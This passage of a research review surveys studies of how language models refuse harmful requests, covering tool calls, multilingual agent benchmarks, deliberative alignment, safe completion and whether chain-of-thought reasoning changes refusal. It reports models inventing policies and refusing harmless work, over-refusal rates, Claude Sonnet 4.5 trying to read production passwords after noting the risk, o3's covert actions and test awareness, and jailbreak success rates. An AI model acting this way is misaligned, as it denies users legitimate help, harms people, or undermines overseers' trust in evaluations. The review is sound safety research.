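In the top three models, training on text alone cut harmful calls and left legitimate ones almost intact. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls but lost some of its legitimate ones. The training failed in the other three. Qwen got stuck repeating the tokens that start a tool call, while Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for anything. The experiment used one recipe and one training run per model, so a different recipe might have avoided these failures. Refusal training in text can therefore carry over to tool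 calls, but the experiment doesn't show that it does so reliably.

They also found a refusal direction using text replies without tools, and steered the models along it at the point where the model either makes a tool call or doesn't. Compared with steering along a random direction, this lowered the share of harmful requests that led to a call by 71.4 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, and raised it by 11.9 in Qwen. The other three models showed no clear result. Among the three models where the training worked cleanly, those that responded more to steering also responded more to training. That fits the idea that text refusal influences tool calls to a different extent in each model, but three models are too few to establish it, and the researchers chose the steering strength separately for each model.

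Refusal evidently had some influence on tool calls even before the extra training. Every model fetched the page less often for harmful requests than for legitimate ones. Six of the seven fetched it almost every time for a harmless task on the same dangerous topic, so these six were responding to what the user wanted to do and not just to the topic.

### Other languages and other tools

In *Lumen-bench*, the largest of these studies, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on 108 unethical workplace requests, such as filtering out female job candidates. They wrote the requests in Portuguese and had a model translate them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. The 21 tools given to the models all had ordinary uses. With a neutral system prompt, 13.64% of the runs led to a harmful action, compared with 2.76% when the prompt told the model to refuse unethical requests.

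Another model judged the 16,822 runs in which a model made a substantive call. It judged that the model simply complied in 86.19% of them and combined a harmful call with a refusal or an objection in 8.57%. The 8.57% figure is uncertain, because one of the researchers checked 21 of the runs that the judge had put in this second group and agreed with only 14 of the labels. Adjusting for such errors gives an estimate of 12.9%, with a range of 4.9% to 24.1%.

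In another 4.07% of these runs, the model used a tool defensively. For example, when a user asked MiniMax-M2.7 to cover up a data breach by deleting logs, the model refused and used a reporting tool to alert the compliance department. If every tool call counted as compliance, this run would have counted as a failure.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no tool calls on the harmful requests. Gemini completed all 110 legitimate tasks in a separate check, so its result wasn't due to an inability to use the tools. The earlier GPT-5.2 did very badly in *Mind the GAP*, but the tests differ too much to show how far OpenAI's models had improved.

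The share of substantive calls that came with a refusal or objection ranged from 3.19% in Spanish to 16.14% in Mandarin, though with the ethical prompt a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, accounted for 218 of the 268 Mandarin cases. Bonás and colleagues also compared each model with itself in English and found reliably higher rates of harmful actions in Hindi and Portuguese with the ethical prompt, and in Hindi and Spanish with the neutral one. The rate in Mandarin, which had the largest share of refusals and objections, was not reliably higher with either prompt.

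*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a more uniform effect with its page-fetching tool. Ten models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and an average of 67.4% in six other languages, and every model's average across those six was higher than its English rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no calls on the harmful requests in *Lumen-bench*, but here it fetched the page for 21.3% of harmful requests in English and 77.4% in Igbo. A model's behavior with one kind of tool is evidently a poor guide to its behavior with another. Fetching a page changes nothing and can look harmless, whereas many of the workplace tools delete files or alter records.

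A harmless reply in another language isn't always a refusal, either. When four small models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of the non-harmful replies that the researchers audited were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model blamed language difficulties or wrote something unusable.

### What tool calls add to the evidence from single letters

When a test allows only a letter as the answer, it is hard to tell whether models fail to refuse because they have no room to or because they are under pressure to answer. In the tool experiments, the models had as much room as they needed, and many wrote a refusal but made the tool call anyway. Refusal can therefore fail even when the length of the response isn't limited.

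This also suggests that adding a comment field to a letter-only format might not be enough. A model could write its objection there and still give the answer, just as a written refusal next to a tool call doesn't cancel the call. Adding a refusal to the list of options worked for most of the models Chen and colleagues tested, probably in part because choosing it meant not choosing a harmful option.

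The two kinds of experiment gave more similar results for instructions. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to give only a letter made a refusal much less likely, and telling it to make a tool call lowered refusal well below the level seen when tools were only visible. In both cases, the instruction to produce a particular kind of output seems to compete with refusal. But tools also reduced refusal when the model was told to write prose, so refusal can fall without an explicit instruction to make a call.

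Writing about a danger first doesn't always stop a model from acting either. Cartagena and Teixeira used a keyword search to sort 254 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a forbidden call. In 222 of them, the model had acknowledged the risk in its reasoning and gone ahead. In one case, it identified an attempt to manipulate it and wrote that it would not help bypass security. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would stop the user if necessary.

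## Training a model to reason over safety rules before it answers

A model can write about a risk and still take it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it made forbidden tool calls. OpenAI designed deliberative alignment to make a model's written reasoning shape its answer. The training teaches the model the text of OpenAI's safety rules and how to apply them in its chain of thought before it answers.

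Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method, trace many safety failures to two features of ordinary training. A model has to answer at once, without using more computation on harder cases. It also has to infer the safety rules from labelled examples, because its training never includes the rules.

Without a chain of thought, a model gets one pass through its layers to choose the first token of its reply. In that pass it has to understand the request, recall any rule that applies, compare the two and settle on a response. With a chain of thought, it can write down the result of each step, and every later token can depend on what it wrote. If $x$ is the prompt, $c$ the chain of thought and $y$ the final answer, then

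$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

This holds even when $y$ is a single letter. But if $P(y\mid x,c)$ is about the same whatever $c$ contains, the reasoning makes no difference.

OpenAI illustrates the idea with o1, a reasoning model it released in December 2024. A user sends an encoded request and tells o1 to complete it without printing the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message and finds that the user wants to take payments that the police can't trace. It considers how it could follow the user's instructions, checks this against the policy on helping people break the law, and only then gives the usual refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." The danger is hard to see before the message is decoded, so a model that had to answer immediately would probably miss it.

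### How the training works

The procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It collects prompts labelled by safety category. For each one, it puts the written rules for that category in the system prompt and has the model write a chain of thought and an answer.
3. A judge model that also has the rules scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
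4. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining chains of thought and answers.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts, and a judge with access to the rules supplies part of the reward.

Removing the rules in step 4 is what makes the model learn them. If $s$ stands for the rules and $\pi_0$ for the model that wrote the examples, the fine-tuning minimises

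$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c,y\mid x)\big],\qquad (c,y)\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,s)$$

The training examples depend on the safety rules $s$, but the model sees only the prompt $x$ during training. It must therefore recall a rule to predict a chain of thought that cites it. Earlier methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, used written rules only to decide which replies were good, so the model never trained on the rules themselves. Deliberative alignment also doesn't need people to write chains of thought or answers.

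Lyu and colleagues argue that a model learns little from tokens it can already predict. If so, training a model to reason over safety rules might affect later parts of its output than ordinary refusal training does. A chain of thought that works through a rule absent from the prompt should contain many tokens the model didn't predict, and these may come hundreds of tokens into the output. This is an inference from their theory, which they didn't test on this kind of training.

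### The results for o1

The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, which answers without a chain of thought. Both models are now old. The table shows the card's scores, converted to error rates.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, standard requests | 1% | 0% |
| Unsafe replies, difficult requests | 28.7% | 8% |
| Unsafe replies, toxic real conversations | 5.5% | 2% |
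| Over-refusal, standard requests | 9% | 7% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 7.6% | 6% |
| Unsafe replies, text with images | 1% | 4% |
| Over-refusal, text with images | 52% | 4% |

On text, o1 was safer than GPT-4o and less likely to refuse harmless requests. On prompts with images, it was slightly less safe but refused far fewer harmless requests. o1 also did better than GPT-4o on four tests of resistance to known jailbreaks. The biggest gain was on StrongREJECT, where OpenAI scored each model only against the most effective 10% of jailbreaks for each prompt.

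These figures show that a model with deliberative alignment can make fewer errors of both kinds, but they don't show that the reasoning caused the improvement, because o1 also differed from GPT-4o in its data, reinforcement learning and safety training. A model that had learned the same rules but answered at once might have achieved some of the same gain. Results also didn't improve with each new version. The earlier o1-preview gave unsafe replies to 6.6% of the difficult requests and refused 2.4% of the harmless ones in XSTest, and both rates were lower than o1's.

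Models may also behave better on tests because they recognise them as tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* used the method to discourage covert actions, which a model hides from its users or developers. Their rate in o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. But the chains of thought often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, and they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the drop. The same doubt applies to refusal tests, which often look artificial, although acting covertly is different from complying with a harmful request.

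A model that recalls rules from memory can also invent rules that don't exist. In one case from the system card, a user asked for help with a study plan for a university application. The model reasoned that this would be academic cheating, likened it to "doping" and refused. A monitor searched 102,443 chains of thought from o1-preview for deception and flagged 91 in which the model had apparently invented a policy and withheld information because of it. This is rare, at 0.09%, but the monitor wasn't searching for mistaken rules, so it may have missed others.

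### The effects of thinking time and of the rules

Guan and colleagues also trained versions of the model without parts of the training procedure. They conclude that fine-tuning on the chains of thought gives the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refines its reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other reasoning models, where reinforcement learning produced larger and more consistent safety gains than fine-tuning. These comparisons help explain which training works best, but every version reasons before it answers.

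*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., 2025) tested the effect of thinking by varying how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini spent on reasoning. As the models reasoned more, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, without any training against those attacks. This is better evidence that thinking helps than the comparison with GPT-4o, because each model's weights stayed the same.

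Some of these attacks did not test refusal. In one, the attacker tried to make the model give a mathematical answer that was one higher than the correct answer. More thinking could at first help this attacker, because the model had to solve the problem before it could add one to the answer. OpenAI's summary of the study also reports attacks whose success didn't fall with more thinking, most clearly on StrongREJECT, which does test refusal. The evidence that longer thinking helps is therefore weaker for harmful requests than the overall result suggests.

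Another approach is to leave the rules in the prompt and not train the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, wrote 103 rules for five settings, including children's stories and biochemical procedures, and tested models on 1,500 prompts. Their method, Align3, has a reasoning model consider how to be helpful, revise its plan for safety, and then check the plan against all the rules. This raised Qwen3-14B's score from 51.03% to 62.92%.

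That score combines safety and helpfulness. An unsafe reply gets zero, and a safe one gets

$$0.3+0.7\,r$$

where $r$ is the share of the relevant helpfulness and style rules that it follows. The gain could therefore come from fewer unsafe replies, from more helpful safe ones, or from both. GPT-4.1, which doesn't write a chain of thought, scored 69.20%, although it was also the model that graded the replies. A strong model can evidently follow written rules quite well without deliberating, at least when it has the rules in front of it.

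The form of the rules may also matter. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that rules written like a legal code can make a model too strict or too brittle, and they add example cases for it to reason from. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) criticises the step in which developers remove the rules from the prompt, because this step ties memorising rules too rigidly to refusing. The paper instead proposes letting the model look up the rules with a tool when it judges that it needs them. Both criticisms concern over-refusal, which fell in o1, so they may apply more to other versions of the method than to OpenAI's.

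### Scoring the answer and not the refusal

Deliberative alignment originally taught models to reason about whether to comply or refuse, but by August 2025 OpenAI had concluded that this was the wrong choice to give them. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI describe two versions of a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. Both asked for the same information, but one was worded neutrally and the other more suspiciously. o3, which was trained with deliberative alignment, refused the suspicious version after checking the policy. It fully answered the neutral version, and the excerpts they print from its chain of thought deal only with the engineering.

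Although this is only one pair of prompts, it shows that a model can reason at length without considering safety. Whether it considers safety may depend on how the request is worded, much as an immediate refusal does.

Safe-completion training still fine-tunes the model on rules but allows three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, or a refusal with a reason and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the product of safety and helpfulness described earlier, and the judges score only the final reply. A refusal now has to be useful as well as correct to earn a reward.

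To test the change, the researchers trained one model to refuse and another to use safe completion, keeping the rest of the training the same. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each prompt. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe as the other model on plainly harmless and malicious ones. On malicious requests, its safe replies scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Its unsafe replies also tended to be less severe.

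Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared replies to 2,000 of the prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's 30% of the time. However, the automated grading found slightly more unsafe replies from the safe-completion model to malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers expect these to be mostly minor.

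This comparison is much cleaner than the one between o1 and GPT-4o, and it is evidence that the new reward helps. Because both models reasoned before they answered, it can't show whether deliberation helps.

### Safe completion with a one-letter answer

Safe completion adds replies between full help and bare refusal, but all of them require sentences. A model that may output only A, B, C or D therefore must still either give a letter or break the format.

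The reward for answering with a letter then depends on how much harm that answer can do. Suppose a judge scores the correct letter in a mildly hazardous biology quiz at 0.95 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, for a product of about 0.86. A refusal in words might get 1 for safety but only 0.4 for helpfulness, because the user asked for a letter. Its product would be 0.4, so training would favour the letter. If all four options are plans for hurting someone, choosing one might still get 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.1 for safety. The product would be 0.09, and training would favour the refusal. These scores are made up, but training favours the answer with the higher product whatever the scores are.

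So safe-completion training gives no reason to expect refusal to return on every short answer, and by its standard the loss of refusal isn't always a failure. Under OpenAI's updated policy, the test is whether a reply would materially help someone do harm. Many of the quiz answers that Epifantsev and colleagues collected probably wouldn't. Replies in which a model chose a harmful option and justified it, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, could give such help, and tool calls can do harm with very few tokens.

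The policy also tells the model to refuse when the user states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable. A model that must answer with a single letter can't express that refusal. OpenAI's experiments used ordinary chat requests, so they didn't test how its models handle this conflict between the policy and the answer format.

### Unsafe behaviour that survives the training

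Developers can also apply deliberative alignment to a model that doesn't already reason, by having a stronger reasoning model write the training examples. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) did this in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* with seven "teacher" models and six small "student" models. The students were chat models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the "base model" to which they attribute unsafe behaviour is the chat model before this extra training, not one that has only been pretrained.

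The training reduced the success rate of PAIR, an automated method that rewrites a request until the model answers it, from 68% to 18% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 88% to 68% on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Bigger teachers didn't reliably produce safer students, even though their own replies were safer.

The researchers then sampled eight replies to each harmful request. In many cases where a student's single reply had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe, so the students had learned to handle these requests but didn't do so consistently. Their unsafe replies still tended to contain reasoning, so learning to write a chain of thought wasn't enough to make the answer safe.

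To see where the unsafe replies came from, Pathmanathan and Huang ran each reply through both the trained student and the original chat model. They compared the activations at the last token:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{h_{\text{trained}}\cdot h_{\text{original}}}{\|h_{\text{trained}}\|\,\|h_{\text{original}}\|}$$

Similarity was higher for unsafe replies, and the two models' next-token predictions also differed less on them. The researchers conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model and remains after the training.

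They used this to pick the reply with the lowest similarity out of the eight. Compared with a single reply, this cut harmful compliance by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% in students also trained with reinforcement learning. Choosing at random had almost no effect before reinforcement learning. Choosing the reply the model was most certain about raised harmful compliance by 46% to 87%.

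The selection results show that similarity to the original model is a useful warning sign of unsafe replies, but they are weaker evidence about what causes those replies. Safety training changes refusals more than it changes helpful answers, so a refusal will look less like the original model's output whatever the cause. Selecting for low similarity may also select for refusal in general. The researchers checked for lost usefulness with mathematics and general-knowledge questions, where scores fell by 8% and 11% before reinforcement learning, but those tests provide little evidence about over-refusal.

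Even so, the inconsistency weakens the claim that deliberation repairs refusal, because most applications use a single reply. A student that refuses a dangerous request in five samples out of eight still has about a 38% chance of giving an unsafe reply each time someone asks.

### An explicit decision before the reply

*ShallowDefend* proposes making use of shallow alignment. If a few early tokens determine the rest of a reply, developers can use those tokens for a clear decision. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants and whether that could cause harm, then a label, "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", and then its reply.

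The researchers knew whether each conversation they had built was harmful or harmless, so a program could check the model's label without judging its reply. The model received a reward of 1 if the label was correct and a reply followed, and 0 otherwise. If no reply had been required, the model could have received the reward on harmful conversations by writing "REFUSE" and stopping.

The harmful conversations spread a request over several messages, which works better against current models than asking directly. The table separates the effect of the format from the effect of the training. XSTest and XSB both measure over-refusal.

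| Model | Safe replies, average | Safe replies, human-written attacks | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| With the format only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| With format and training | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| With the format only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
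| With format and training | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Asking for an assessment and a decision, without changing the weights, helped Qwen a lot and Llama a little. Most of Llama's improvement came from the training. The paper reports "somewhat higher over-refusal", which is an understatement, since both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB. X-Boundary, which trains a model to separate harmful from harmless content in its activations, also improved Llama's average, raising it to 86.3%. It involves no written assessment, so deliberation isn't the only way to get most of this gain.

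The researchers next removed parts of the format and retrained Llama, using a separate model to judge the replies. Removing the decision reduced safety the most. On human-written attacks, the retrained model was less safe than the original, even though it still wrote an assessment. Removing the assessment but keeping the decision reduced safety much less, and mainly made the model worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. In this experiment, reasoning made the decision more accurate, but most of the protection came from having to state a decision. This is some of the most direct evidence on what deliberation contributes, and it suggests that reasoning plays a smaller role than is usually claimed.

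Forcing the label shows that it affects the reply. When the researchers wrote "REFUSE" for the untrained models, every reply on 104 harmful conversations was safe. When they wrote "COMPLY", safety collapsed in the untrained models but stayed much higher in the trained ones, so the training had changed the replies as well as the labels. The protection weakened when some harmful text followed a forced "REFUSE". The untrained models quickly lost most of their safety, while the trained Llama lost it gradually. The trained Qwen did little better than its untrained version once the harmful text was longer.

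The decision label is itself a forced short output, because the model has to choose one word from a fixed list, but the model can still refuse because one of those words means "refuse". A developer who needs a letter or a number could put a decision field before the answer field and have the program discard the answer whenever the decision is "REFUSE". This resembles the fifth option that Chen and colleagues added to their questions, except that the decision would come before the model compares the options. *ShallowDefend* tested conversations, not quizzes or forms. A model without the training might also leave such a field unused, as some did in *PhantomFill*.

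All of these methods need tokens before the answer, which take time and money and which some systems don't allow. Wang, Tang and colleagues point out in *More Thinking, Less Talking* that written safety reasoning can also leak harmful information and show attackers how the model decides. They aim to build the benefits of deliberation into the model's parameters so that it doesn't have to write out its reasoning. That would suit one-letter answers better than a long chain of thought, but the model would again face the original difficulty of applying the rule in the single pass that chooses its first token.

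## Whether thinking changes the decision to refuse

A model can write several hundred tokens about whether a request is harmful and then give the same reply it would have given without them. For thinking to count as real deliberation about refusal, three things should be true:

- The outcome is open when thinking starts. What the model has computed by the end of the prompt doesn't already settle whether it will refuse.
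- The thinking moves the outcome. A different chain of thought, or none, would sometimes lead to a different reply.
- Thinking lowers both error rates, harmful compliance and over-refusal. A model that refuses more of everything after thinking has become more cautious, but no better at telling requests apart.

A little probability theory separates the first two conditions. Let $q_x$ be the share of runs in which a model refuses request $x$, and $q_{x,c}$ the share after one particular chain of thought $c$. Then

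$$q_x(1-q_x)=\mathbb{E}_c\big[q_{x,c}(1-q_{x,c})\big]+\operatorname{Var}_c(q_{x,c})$$

The left side measures how much the outcome varies. The first term on the right is the variation that remains once the thought is fixed, and the last term is the variation between thoughts. If half of a model's thoughts always lead to refusal and the other half never do, all of the variation is between thoughts. If a model always refuses, every term is zero, even if it refuses only because it thinks first. Researchers therefore also have to test what the model does without thinking.

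### Predicting the outcome before any thinking

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning (14B) and GPT-OSS-20B. The models were given 2,500 harmful requests written to get past refusal and 2,885 harmless ones, most of which sound harmful. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers judged it to be one.

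The researchers trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the thought to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The probe scored a random refused request above a random accepted one 84% to 95% of the time (an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. Its balanced accuracy, which gives refusals and compliance equal weight, was 76% to 88%. The first word of the thought barely predicted refusal, probably because most thoughts start the same way, so the information was in the activations rather than the text.

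Probes at earlier positions did poorly for most of the request and improved sharply near its end, as expected, since the purpose of a request is often unclear until the last few words. The improvement means that the model was already leaning strongly toward refusing or complying before it wrote anything.

That leaning was harder to see in the middle of the thought. To follow it, Ri and colleagues calculated

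$$J(t)=\frac{\|\mu_R(t)-\mu_C(t)\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W(t)}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the average activations at point $t$ in thoughts that end in refusal and in compliance, and the denominator is the spread within the two groups. In all four models, $J$ was high at the start, fell during the thought and rose again at the end. Five other models showed the same pattern. The dip could mean that the models were less committed halfway through. It could also mean only that thoughts about different requests differ most in the middle, which makes the denominator larger.

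*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports a different pattern in reasoning models that do badly on safety tests. In these models, the refusal signal measured by a probe stayed about as high as in well-aligned ones for most of the thought, then dropped sharply just before the answer. The paper also found that cutting the thought short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. So a strong refusal signal early in the thought doesn't guarantee a refusal.

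### How much the rest of the thought adds

To find out when the outcome settles, Ri and colleagues sampled eight thoughts for each request and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of its length. After each cut they sampled eight final answers. If $q_m$ is the share of refusals after shortened thought $m$, their measure is

$$\text{continuation variance}=\mathbb{E}_m\big[4q_m(1-q_m)\big]$$

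The measure of disagreement among answers would average 0.875 if every answer were a coin flip. In all four models, it was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the thought, and it fell further with longer portions. A value of 0.2 could mean that about one answer in 20 differs from the rest after every thought, or that a fifth of the thoughts leave the answer a coin flip and the others determine it.

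Apart from the factor of 4, this is the first term on the right of the earlier equation. It leaves out differences between thoughts, so it can't show whether the request or the first fifth of the thought settled the outcome. Answers that agree after 20% of a thought may also differ from the answers after all of it. This happened in most of the models, where longer portions of the thought led to more compliance with both harmful and harmless requests. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little.

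The researchers also compared each model with and without thinking, using 32 answers per request in each setting. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. Where it changed, thinking usually reduced one kind of error and increased the other. Qwen, Olmo and Phi complied more with harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones when thinking was on. GPT-OSS, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, did the reverse. No model consistently reduced both kinds of error.

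This is the strongest evidence against real deliberation, because it tests what thinking achieves and not just when the outcome becomes predictable. Thinking did change the majority outcome for up to 30% of requests, which is a lot for text that supposedly only rationalises a decision, but it didn't improve the models' judgement overall.

### Changes of mind

Reasoning models often appear to switch between refusing and complying as they think. Ri and colleagues had three other models label each sentence in a sample of thoughts as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the thoughts contained at least one switch between refusal and compliance. For each switch, the researchers cut the thought off once before it and once after it, sampled 100 answers from each point and tested whether the refusal rate had changed.

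| Model | Switches per thought | Switches that changed the refusal rate, per thought | Share that changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

About three quarters of all switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed with one another. For example, a model might write "but this could be dangerous" when it would comply regardless. When a switch had a detectable effect, it moved the answers in the direction the text suggested 87% to 98% of the time.

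With 100 answers on each side, the test would usually miss a change from 50% to 60%, so some of the switches that seemed to have no effect may have had a small one. GPT-OSS switched least often, but its switches were the most likely to have an effect. Counting switches is therefore a poor way to judge how much a model deliberates.

### Fixing the thought

Yamaguchi and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They gave four open models 2,446 harmful or borderline requests and sampled five thoughts for each request, then five answers for each thought. One of the four, GPT-OSS-20B, scored every answer, including its own, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing help. The researchers compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a request with the average standard deviation among answers that followed the same thought.

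| Model | All answers to a request | Answers after the same thought | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Once the thought was fixed, the answers varied much less. The researchers conclude that the chain of thought causally influences refusal.

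Part of the reduction in standard deviation would occur even if thoughts had no influence on the answers. Suppose a model gives five answers after each of five thoughts, and by chance one answer scores 1 while the other 24 score 0. The standard deviation of all 25 answers is 0.196. Within individual thoughts, it is 0.4 for the thought with the odd answer and 0 for the other four. The average is 0.08, a reduction of 59%. But this effect can't explain the 93% reduction in GPT-OSS. Every model also had some requests where certain thoughts led to refusal and others to compliance, with almost no variation after any one thought, which makes the causal claim convincing for those requests.

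How much the answers to the same request varied depended heavily on the model. A request whose answers split evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5. GPT-OSS's average standard deviation was 0.045, the same as if 9% of requests split evenly and the rest never varied. For the DeepSeek model based on Llama, the equivalent figure is 42%.

### One opening sentence

To see where in the thought the outcome settled, the researchers chose 32 requests per model for which different thoughts led to clearly different outcomes. They kept the first sentence of a thought, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. In the DeepSeek model based on Llama, most of the variation in outcome disappeared within a few sentences, often after the first. In GPT-OSS, it disappeared gradually over the whole thought.

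The wording of that first sentence could have a large effect on the score. For one request about a crime, an opening that described someone asking the question led to an average score of 0.00 over 15 continuations, while one that described the model as trying to work out how someone might commit the crime led to 0.98. But some other openings in which the model took on the task led mostly to refusal. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in the second DeepSeek model, which learned from the same teacher.

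DeepSeek made both models by distillation, training a smaller model to imitate text from a larger one. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that such models may learn what deliberation looks like without learning to use it. That is plausible, but the difference from GPT-OSS could also come from GPT-OSS's larger size or from the requests, which were not the same. The printed examples for the DeepSeek model are mostly plainly harmful, while those for GPT-OSS are borderline, such as a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal. A model may take longer to decide borderline cases.

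Another experiment on the DeepSeek model based on Llama supports the causal claim. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, changed the model's activations to weaken refusal. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original thought, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote a new thought under the changed activations. The new thought kept 48% of this effect even after the researchers stopped changing the activations. The text of a thought can therefore maintain a refusal or help reverse one, whether or not the model was undecided when it began thinking.

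### How both findings can hold

The two papers' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Ri and colleagues found that answers vary little after the first fifth of a thought, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found the same after a whole thought. Both results would follow if the request determines whether the model refuses in many cases, and the opening of the thought determines it in most of the others.

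A probe can accurately predict refusal before thinking starts even if thinking decides some of the cases. Suppose a model's initial leaning settles 76% of requests, and thinking decides the other 24%, with refusal and compliance equally likely. A perfect probe would be right about the 76% and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 88%, the highest that Ri and colleagues report. At their lowest accuracy, 76%, thinking could decide up to 48% of requests. Real probes also make mistakes on requests that are already settled, so the true shares are probably smaller, but they needn't be zero.

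The requests also differ. Ri and colleagues averaged over large sets, in which a few requests whose outcome depends on the thought have little effect on the result. The sentence-by-sentence experiment used only requests of that kind, so it shows what happens with them but not how common they are.

An early signal may also reflect concern rather than a decision to refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small study of medical requests, found signs of concern while the model was still reading 11 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse, and none in 20 harmless requests. But the same signs appeared in all six harmful requests that the model answered, and signs of refusal mostly appeared only once it began to reply. Ri and colleagues trained their probe on the outcome, which is probably why it could predict more.

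In the distilled models, refusal seems to depend largely on the opening sentence of the thought, much as it depends on opening words like "I cannot" in an ordinary chat model's reply. This fits Lyu and colleagues' argument that language models tend to continue a text in the way it began. The parallel is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose outcomes settled more gradually on the selected requests. In all four models that Ri and colleagues tested, the first word of the thought also indicated the outcome far less clearly than the first word of a refusal does.

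### Skipping and extending the thought

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFECHAIN* that six DeepSeek models distilled from R1 were safer when they skipped thinking. They tested each model with an empty thought, with one short sentence telling it not to think much, and with a long thought forced past the normal stopping point. The table shows the share of safe responses on StrongREJECT, a set of plainly harmful requests, and on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised ones.

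| Model and test | Normal thought | No thought | Short thought | Long thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, StrongREJECT | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| 7B, StrongREJECT | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| 70B, StrongREJECT | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| 1.5B, WildJailbreak | 48.8% | 92.8% | 68.4% | 61.2% |
| 7B, WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| 70B, WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

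Skipping, shortening and lengthening the thought each made the models safer. The researchers suggest that a model without a thought defaults to safe behavior, while a very long thought lets it detect its own mistakes. Both explanations may be right, but together they imply that the normal length was about the least safe choice for these models.

Part of the improvement from skipping the thinking comes from how responses were scored. Jiang and colleagues judged the thought and the answer together, so leaving the thought empty also removed any unsafe text it might have contained. On StrongREJECT, 22.4% of responses combined an unsafe thought with a safe answer, which explains some, but not all, of the rise from 36.4% to 99.7%.

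The study didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests in these settings, which is a more serious gap. Ri and colleagues did measure this and found that Qwen, Olmo and Phi refused more harmless requests when they didn't think first. The DeepSeek results therefore show that thinking can weaken refusal, but not that the models judged requests better without it.

### Deciding before thinking

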